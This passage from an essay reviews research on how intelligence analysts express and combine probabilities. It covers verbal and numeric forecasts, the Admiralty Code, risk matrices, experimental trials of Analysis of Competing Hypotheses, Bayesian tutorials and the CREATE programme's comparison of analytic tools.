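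In the fourth experiment, people given ranges, such as "0.70 to 0.80", did no better than people given words. This matters for Co-Arg, whose grades come with ranges. To find the chance that four independent claims graded "likely (55–70%)" are all true, a reader has to raise both ends of the range to the fourth power, which gives 9 to 24 percent, and few readers will do that in their heads.

People also combine verbal forecasts differently from numeric ones. Mislavsky and Gaertig's *Combining Probability Forecasts* (2022) reports eight studies with 7,334 participants. When two advisers both gave a number, people tended to average the numbers, so two forecasts of 60 percent made 60 percent. When both advisers called an event "likely", people were more inclined to conclude that it was "very likely". *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022) describes the same effect for unlikely events, where two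 forecasts of "rather unlikely" moved people towards "quite unlikely". The researchers tried several explanations but found no strong evidence for any single one, according to Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds*.

Neither habit is right in general. Suppose two advisers each arrive at 60 percent, starting from even odds:

- If both rely on the same evidence, the answer is 60 percent.
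- If they have independent evidence, each has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and together they give 69 percent.

If the starting probability was 80 percent instead, each adviser's independent evidence counted against the event, and their combined evidence lowers the probability to 36 percent. The right method depends on the advisers' starting probabilities and how much evidence they share, not on whether they used words. Strueder and Windschitl note that in work on numerical forecasts, people often ignored whether their advisers were independent.

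If two items of evidence each make a hypothesis "likely", a tool that uses the maximum rule leaves it at "likely". A colleague who reads the two grades but not the tool's answer may well take the hypothesis to be "very likely".

### One number for each word

A decision model multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest total, so someone has to convert "likely" into a single number. Suppose that raiding a sect's compound is worthwhile only if there is at least a 65 percent chance that the sect is armed. Kent's chart gives 75 percent for "likely", the midpoint of Directive 203's band is 67.5, and the midpoint of Co-Arg's is 62.5. A "likely" judgment would therefore justify a raid under the first two conventions but not under Co-Arg's.

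Kosheleva and Kreinovich, in *How Intelligence Community Interprets Imprecise Evaluative Linguistic Expressions*, suggest using a record of outcomes to assign numbers to words. If analysts called 40 predictions "probable" and 30 came true, "probable" means 75 percent. This is sensible for an agency that keeps such records, though the figure would describe that agency's past judgements and might not fit another agency's.

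Kosheleva and Kreinovich apply the idea less convincingly, because they treat Kent's percentages as frequencies he had observed, whereas Kent and Foster chose the figures first and then assigned words to them. Kosheleva and Kreinovich then derive the figures mathematically. An estimate of a probability p from n cases has a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is smaller near 0 and 1, so probabilities that people can just tell apart lie closer together at the ends. With seven levels, numbered i from 0 to 6, this gives p = sin²(πi/12), or 0, 7, 25, 50, 75, 93 and 100 percent.

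Those are Kent's numbers, except that he had 30 where the formula gives 25. Kosheleva and Kreinovich attribute the difference to a small sample, but Kent's numbers did not come from a sample. The derivation is still a reasonable argument for making the bands at the ends of the scale narrow, as Directive 203 does. It is not evidence of how often analysts are right when they write "probable".

### B3 or C2?

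The Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War, uses two ordinal scales. Letters grade the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and numbers grade the information from 1 (completely credible) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the grader can't judge. Anyone who converts the letters to the numbers 1 to 6 and averages them therefore treats a source of unknown reliability as worse than one known to be unreliable.

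Most reports are said to get a B2. *From Unreliable Sources* cites Daniel Irwin and David Mandel's explanation that B2 is the "accountability sweet spot" because it lets graders endorse information without sounding overconfident or uncritical. That may protect the grader, but a grade that most reports share can't help an analyst choose between them.

B2 is better than both B3 and C2, but the code has no rule for ranking B3 against C2. Adding the positions of the letter and the number gives both grades a five, but only because both scales are numbered in equal steps. Under Tucker's reading, in which the letter is a likelihood and the number is a base rate, the ranking depends on figures that the code doesn't contain. For example, if a B source has a likelihood ratio of 9, a 2 means a base rate of 60 percent, and a 3 means 40 percent, then B3 gives a probability of 86 percent. C2 is below that,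 at 82 percent, if a C source has a ratio of 3, and above it, at 88 percent, if the ratio is 5.

Tucker's objection to leaving the grades uncombined is therefore practical. Keeping them apart is reasonable when someone first files the report, since a doubtful source and a surprising claim call for different checks. But whoever eventually decides whether to believe the report has to combine the grades in their head. The same difficulty arises when information passes through several people. Tucker multiplies their reliabilities, so if a source who is 0.9 reliable repeats a report that was 0.5 reliable, the result is 0.45. There is no equivalent calculation for a B source who repeats what a D source said.

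To give the letters a firmer basis, a 2003 NATO standard tied them to how often a source's past reports were true. This frequency counts every report equally, so an adversary can supply 99 true but trivial reports and then one damaging lie, and the source will still have a record of 99 percent. Cohen's ordered list of tests is less vulnerable to this tactic.

### Risk matrices

Organisations that rank hazards often use a risk matrix, a grid with grades of likelihood along one side and grades of severity along the other. Many versions number the grades from 1 to 5 and multiply them. A hazard with likelihood 1 and severity 5 then scores 5, and a hazard with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6. If the designers had numbered the same grades from 3 to 7, the hazards would score 21 and 20, and the first would rank higher.

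Defining the grades by real quantities doesn't solve the problem, because each grade covers a range. Suppose each likelihood grade covers 20 percentage points and each severity grade covers 20 deaths. An attack with a 39 percent chance of killing 39 people gets 2 for likelihood and 2 for severity, which multiply to a score of 4. An attack with a 41 percent chance of killing 21 people gets 3 and 2, a score of 6. The first attack has the lower score but about 15 expected deaths, compared with about 9 for the second.

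In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can even rank hazards worse than chance would. This happens when probable hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. A small example has only two grades, "low" and "high", with the border at 50 percent and 50 deaths:

| Attack | Probability | Deaths | Grades | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 35 | low, low | 14 |
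| Y | 60% | 15 | high, low | 9 |
| Z | 15% | 60 | low, high | 9 |

The matrix puts X last, although X is the most dangerous of the three. Terrorist plots plausibly follow this pattern, since small attacks are much more common than large ones. An analyst who used Co-Arg's grades for likelihood would also put every plot with a probability between 0 and 50 percent in the same row.

### Figures with little behind them

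A precise figure can cause the opposite error by making a weak judgement look well founded. The US National Intelligence Council explained in 2007 that it avoided numerical ratings because they would imply "more rigor than we intend". The concern is legitimate. In the earlier example, one informant's report raised the probability that a sect was armed from 20 to 43 percent. If the analyst could defend any base rate from 10 to 40 percent, the answer could be anywhere from 25 to 67 percent, and giving only "43 percent" would hide that range.

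Replacing the figure with a word doesn't show that its basis is weak either, as the assumed "likely" for Hakka's funds showed. The word is a less precise statement of the probability and adds no information about the evidence. A range that the analyst could defend shows the weakness better, especially if the statement of analytic confidence gives the reasons for the range.

Barbara Mellers, who worked on the rounding study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision can be justified, but that words and coarse scales made geopolitical forecasts less accurate, especially those by the best forecasters. For most judgements, rounded percentages are a good compromise. By the formula for rounding, writing probabilities to the nearest ten points adds only about 0.0008 to a calibrated forecaster's average Brier score, and the nearest five points adds about 0.0002. "About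 45 percent" is almost as informative as 43 percent and doesn't imply that someone measured it.

Rounding to the nearest 10 percent fails for rare events because it turns both 1 percent and 4 percent into zero. Friedman told the museum that the gains from precision were especially large for such events. The difference hardly affects the Brier score, but an attack that would kill 1,000 people has an expected toll of 10 deaths at 1 percent and 40 at 4 percent. Below about 10 percent, an analyst should write the odds, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 25.

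## Do structured tools improve analysts' judgement?

A structured analytic technique is a fixed procedure that analysts use, on paper or in software, to organise their reasoning. The 2004 US law that led to Directive 203 also requires intelligence agencies to use such techniques. The George Mason tools are elaborate examples. The best-known simple one is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer of the CIA described in a 1999 book. Psychologists have run several controlled tests of ACH, and some of its weaknesses resemble those of the symbolic tools.

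### The matrix

In ACH, the analyst lists rival hypotheses across the top of a table and items of evidence down the side. Only one hypothesis can be true, and together they should cover every possibility. The analyst grades each item's credibility and relevance, then works along the row and marks how consistent the item is with each hypothesis, from "very inconsistent" to "very consistent". The analyst removes items that fit every hypothesis equally well, because they don't help to choose between them. Finally, the analyst adds up only the inconsistent marks and prefers the hypothesis with the fewest. This rule follows the philosopher Karl Popper's view that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it.

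Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, give a small example. Police want to know whether a graffiti suspect is a gang member or a street artist. A background check and one informant point to a street artist, and a much better informant points to a gang member. The informants' ratings use the Admiralty Code, and the scores follow the usual ACH software:

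| Evidence | Credibility, relevance | Gang member | Street artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background check: "likely" a street artist | medium, medium | very inconsistent, 2 | very consistent, 0 |
| Informant rated F3: a street artist | low, low | inconsistent, 0.5 | consistent, 0 |
| Informant rated A1: a gang member | high, high | very consistent, 0 | very inconsistent, 4 |
| Total inconsistency | | 2.5 | 4 |

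ACH therefore favours "gang member". Bayes' rule gives the same answer, with a probability of 84 percent, if "likely" means 75 percent and the two informants are right 55 and 95 percent of the time. But the ACH scores are numbers that somebody chose to represent words. If the software gave the background check 3.75 points instead of 2, and raised the scores for the grades in between to match, every word would keep its rank, but the totals would be 4.25 and 4, and ACH would favour "street artist".

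Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) also discards information by scoring hypotheses only on the evidence inconsistent with them. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compares two hypotheses. The first has four highly consistent items of evidence and one highly inconsistent item. The second has almost nothing in its favour and one mildly inconsistent item. ACH prefers the second because its inconsistent evidence is weaker. Popper's argument about refutation concerned universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes, but few intelligence hypotheses are universal, and a single report seldom refutes one.

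ACH can lose a lot of information even when no evidence is inconsistent with either hypothesis. Suppose each of five independent items has a 90 percent chance of turning up if one hypothesis is true and a 50 percent chance if its rival is. An analyst could fairly mark all five as consistent with both, so ACH would score the hypotheses equally. But each item has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, so Bayesian updating on all five raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50 to 95 percent.

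The ACH matrix has no place for base rates, which the National Academies include among the objections to ACH. ACH also doesn't define "consistent", which an analyst might take to mean the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, the reverse, or a general resemblance. The George Mason tools are clearer because they specify which probability to grade.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half had just taken a course in ACH and had to use it. The other half took the course afterwards and could work as they liked. Everyone had to judge which of four tribes a detainee belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 attributes (such as having a job) were in each tribe, and which of these the detainee had.

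The base rates matter a great deal in this problem. The third column below is what the 12 attributes would imply if the tribes were equally common:

| Tribe | Share of population | Probability from the attributes alone | Probability with base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% |

An analyst who left out the base rates would pick Acanda, which is the least probable. Karvetski and Mandel report that the ACH group was less likely than the control group to use the base rates.

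| Measure | ACH group | Control group | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% | 100% |
| Average error per tribe | 26 points | 21 points | 0 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the attributes | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1 |

The control group did a little better on the sum and on accuracy. Both gaps were about 0.45 standard deviations (psychologists often count 0.5 as medium), but with 25 people in each group they could be due to chance. Both groups did badly. On the accuracy measure, someone who ignored the evidence and gave every tribe 25 percent would have been about 13 points off.

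ACH users were far better at telling which attributes were useful (a gap of 1.59), but their probability estimates were no more accurate. In the control group, people who judged usefulness well also tended to give more accurate estimates, while among ACH users the two were barely related. A likely reason is that the matrix helps people see which evidence matters, but the counting rule then doesn't use that information.

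The trial tested whether a course in ACH improves on the tables that analysts already draw, and it found no gain in accuracy. It didn't compare structure with no structure, because 80 percent of the control group drew up an ACH-style table without being told to, as Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*. Most of the ACH group also ignored the rule that only inconsistent evidence counts.

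### Correcting the answers afterwards

Mandel and colleagues then improved the analysts' answers by arithmetic alone. They replaced each person's four probabilities with the closest set that adds up to 100 percent. For example, 20, 30, 40 and 30 add up to 120, so each loses five points, giving 15, 25, 35 and 25. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it further, to 9 points.

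Part of this gain has nothing to do with the analysts' knowledge. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a comparable amount, because random answers average out to about 25 percent for each tribe, which is closer to the truth than most individuals' answers were. But only the analysts' averages ranked the tribes more accurately as the group grew. Most of the reduction in error came from averaging two or three people. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent made the result slightly worse.

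An agency could apply both corrections to any set of numerical judgements, whatever method the analysts had used, but it couldn't apply them directly to symbolic grades. Rating all three of a set of rival explanations "likely" is the same kind of error as giving four tribes probabilities that add up to 177 percent. To correct it, the agency would first have to convert the words to numbers.

### Copied evidence and coded informants

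In a 2020 experiment, Karvetski, Mandel and Daniel Irwin had mock analysts judge three hypotheses before and after using ACH. Two of the cues were perfectly correlated, so the second added no information. ACH users tended to rate the two as if they were independent, and did so even more when the experimenters made the redundancy easier to notice. Their probabilities were less coherent after ACH than before, and not significantly more or less accurate than a control group's. Pooled judgements from before ACH were more accurate than those from after, and the difference grew with the size of the pool.

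ACH users tend to count a copied report twice. The maximum rule errs in the opposite direction, giving a second report of equal grade no weight even when it is independent.

Real evidence usually comes in words and codes, so Karvetski and Mandel used both in the graffiti experiment. The 227 participants were Canadian graduates who were not recruited as analysts. Before seeing any cases, they gave the percentages they attached to "likely", "highly likely" and three Admiralty ratings. The researchers used these figures to calculate what each person should have concluded by Bayes' rule. They also included pairs of mirror-image cases, in which the same evidence pointed in opposite directions.

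ACH made no significant difference to any of the main measures of coherence. In both groups, the probabilities of "gang member" and "street artist" added up to between 113 and 121 percent on average. Both groups were also too cautious. Once rescaled to add up to 100, their answers were on average 13 points from an even chance, whereas their own figures implied 33. Careless initial figures may explain part of that gap, because about a third of the participants had given 0 or 100 percent to at least one term, which pushes a Bayesian calculation towards certainty. ACH users were slightly less consistent between mirror-image cases, with an average difference of 22 points against 18 for the control group. This effect of 0.20 was just short of statistical significance.

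ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. If someone thinks an informant's claim has a 50 percent chance of being true, the claim should favour neither hypothesis. In the matrices, such claims still had about a third of the effect of a perfectly reliable one. Users apparently marked whether a claim's content matched a hypothesis and paid too little attention to whether the claim was true.

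### Confirmation bias

Heuer designed ACH mainly against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a favoured hypothesis and neglect the evidence against it. Studies of whether it works have had mixed results, and according to Dhami and colleagues, many used very small samples. In their own experiment, 161 university staff and students saw the same evidence in one of three layouts. People who saw the hypotheses in rows were significantly less likely to rely only on supporting evidence. Neither plain text nor the ACH layout, which puts hypotheses in columns, had this benefit. The researchers had expected rows to help because people can read through one hypothesis at a time.

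In a test of 62 Dutch military analysts, most showed no confirmation bias. The tasks were simple, with two hypotheses and 12 items whose meaning was already marked, so analysts may do worse when judging a favourite theory of their own. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a warning like Cogent's, which flags a hypothesis with only favouring arguments, would change much.

In the most recent trial, *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026), 159 psychologists and psychology students played expert witnesses in a case of alleged child abuse. Each received a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Those hired by the defence identified more evidence against the allegation than those hired by the alleged victim's lawyer. ACH had no significant effect on this difference, or on how credible participants thought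 the allegation was. The control group was also told to consider alternative hypotheses, as German courts require, so the trial shows only that the ACH matrix added nothing detectable to that instruction. The trial had enough participants to detect a medium effect, but could have missed a small one.

### Teaching analysts to count cases

Training in probability looks more promising than ACH. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) tested 43 trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school. Each solved eight problems, took a short tutorial and then solved eight more. In a typical problem, half of a population belongs to Group A and half to Group B, and 60 percent of A and 20 percent of B have some attribute. The trainee had to judge how probable it was that a person with the attribute belonged to each group.

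The tutorial taught trainees to turn percentages into cases and draw them as a tree. For example, if 100 people are split evenly between groups A and B, and 30 people in A and 10 in B have an attribute, then 30 of the 40 people with the attribute are in A. A person with the attribute therefore has a 75 percent chance of being in A and a 25 percent chance of being in B. A common mistake is to repeat the percentages in the question and answer 60 and 20, which add up to 80 instead of 100.

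The trainees' two answers added up to 91 percent on average before the tutorial and 99 percent after it. Excluding three people who had mostly answered 50–50 at first, the share whose answers added up to 100 percent on all eight problems rose from 54 to 83 percent. Trainees also had to say which group they thought the person was in. The share who always named the group they had just called more probable rose from 53 to 83 percent, though the tutorial had not mentioned this.

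The study had no control group, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The second test came immediately after the lesson, though other experiments with similar trees have found that the skill lasts for five weeks to three months. The two groups were the same size in every problem, so the test didn't measure whether the trainees had learned to use base rates, which the ACH experiment suggests analysts need most. Some Canadian intelligence courses have since adopted the tutorial. Mandel himself thought Bayes' theorem would be of limited use to analysts as long as most assessments are in words and few rest on quantified evidence.

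### Four systems side by side

The US programme CREATE (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation) could have shown how symbolic grades compare with Bayesian networks in use. IARPA started it in January 2017 as a four-and-a-half-year effort. An independent team from Good Judgment Inc. and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory put six systems into one test environment, two of them controls based on Google Docs:

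| System | Method | People per group | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Arg (George Mason) | argument trees with symbolic grades | up to 12 | theory of evidence and tree-building |
| BARD (Monash) | Bayesian networks built by a group | 12 | Bayesian reasoning and network-building |
| SWARM (Melbourne) | free collaborative argument on an online platform | 24 | minimal |
| TRACE (Syracuse) | existing structured techniques | 1 | minimal |
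| Concur (control) | shared documents | 12 | minimal |
| Conclude (control) | documents | 1 | minimal |

BARD users work in groups by the Delphi method, giving their judgements and revising them over several rounds (*BARD*, 2020). The software guides them through building the network and partly automates the written report. They must supply the probabilities, which many analysts doubt they can do, but they share the task.

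Boicu and colleagues describe how the evaluation worked. Volunteers received invented intelligence problems, such as which surface-to-air missile system one country was selling to another, and chose a system for each problem. Evaluators scored the final report on four criteria:

1. the hypotheses and the accuracy of the answer
2. the structure and reasoning of the argument
3. the handling of sources and their credibility
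4. the identification of missing information and assumptions

Only half of the first criterion concerns whether the answer was right. A team could reason carefully from the evidence, state its assumptions, reach the wrong conclusion and still score well. This is a sensible way to judge analysts, who can be unlucky, but a high score wouldn't show that a method gives accurate probabilities. Co-Arg's software also drafts a report that sets out the argument and its assumptions, so its users might earn points for text the program wrote.

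Boicu and colleagues give no scores for any of the six systems, so their paper contains no controlled evidence that symbolic grades improve judgement. They published it in 2018, after the first two-year phase and two years before the group's long evaluation report.

The design would have made the scores hard to interpret in any case. People who chose BARD may have been more comfortable with probability than people who chose SWARM, and Boicu and colleagues note that the keenest users of a system probably joined its earliest teams. Each member of a Co-Arg team could submit a report, while the other team systems produced one report per team. The systems also differed in group size, training and how much people talked to each other. If BARD had beaten Co-Arg, the result would not have shown whether Bayes' rule was the reason. A test of the calculation alone would give every group the same tree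 and evidence and change only the rule that combines the judgements.

### Argument maps without numbers

An argument map is essentially a George Mason tree without the grades. Johansson (2024), in *Argument Mapping in Intelligence Analysis*, argues for leaving the grades out. A map should have one main claim, and analysts should compare any rival hypotheses beforehand, by ACH or Bayesian analysis, then draw a separate map for each remaining hypothesis. Even if some boxes could be given a number, numbering every box may mislead, depending on what the boxes contain.

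Like a George Mason tree, a map makes the reasoning visible. Johansson adds that it shows a group exactly where its members disagree, which makes it harder for one dominant person to sway the group. These claims are plausible, but they rest on reasoning about what maps should do, not on measurements of their effects. It looks doubtful that mapping also counters the neglect of base rates, a claim Johansson reports from the textbook by Randolph Pherson and Heuer. They argue that mapping encourages analysts to record all the facts that support each supposition, but a base rate isn't a fact about the case in hand, and an empty map doesn't prompt anyone to look for it.

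The experiments on ACH suggest that structure helps people to read evidence. Filling in the matrix made British analysts much better at recognising useful evidence, and a change of layout alone reduced one kind of bias among students. The large gains in accuracy, however, came from a few lines of arithmetic applied to the finished answers. This comparison somewhat favours calculation, because the tribe problem supplied every number and its correct answer was a Bayesian calculation. Even so, it is a bad sign for the George Mason tools if their main strength is the tree, because they combine its branches using minimum and maximum rules. An analyst could keep the tree and combine the branches in some other way.

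### What the laboratory leaves out

Analysts working on the tribe problem had to assume that the detainee had taken a truth serum. Real intelligence sources can lie, and a lie can distort a conclusion more than an arithmetic error. In the graffiti example, if there is a one in five chance that the A1 informant has a grudge and would call the suspect a gang member regardless, the probability that the suspect is a street artist rises from 16 to 48 percent. An ACH user could only lower the informant's credibility. Moving it from "high" to "medium" leaves "gang member" ahead, with 2.5 points of inconsistency against 3, while moving it to "low" puts "street artist" ahead, with 2 against 2.5. The answer would then depend on a choice between two vague words. The symbolic tools also handle this doubt by lowering a grade. None of the trials described here tested which method works best when a source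 is trying to deceive.

The ACH trials also gave participants the evidence and usually the hypotheses. Real analysts have to come up with hypotheses themselves and notice what information is missing. Designers of argument trees can fairly object that these tasks leave out what a tree does best, because analysts can see from an empty branch what they still need to find out. A fair trial would hide some of the evidence and count how many participants asked for it. CREATE's fourth criterion, though, did give credit for identifying missing information.

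None of these experiments asked about the distant future either. Real forecasts would be a better test, but a hard one to run. The CIA's Bayesian trials used live questions, but none of the feared events happened during the trials. The US intelligence agencies later ran a prediction market, in which analysts bet on events, and its supporters reported that it forecast more accurately than traditional analysis. Mandel (2019) favours such statistical methods, but advised readers to be somewhat sceptical that the market was more accurate and that the wisdom of the crowd was the reason.

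The answers to many intelligence questions never become known. Otzipka and Volbert's abuse case was designed to have no correct answer, and the truth about a sect like Hakka might never be known. In such cases, researchers have to judge the quality of the reasoning or check whether the probabilities are coherent. Coherence is worth checking because people whose probabilities add up tend to forecast better. But probabilities can be coherent without being informative, as when someone answers "50 percent" to every yes-or-no question.
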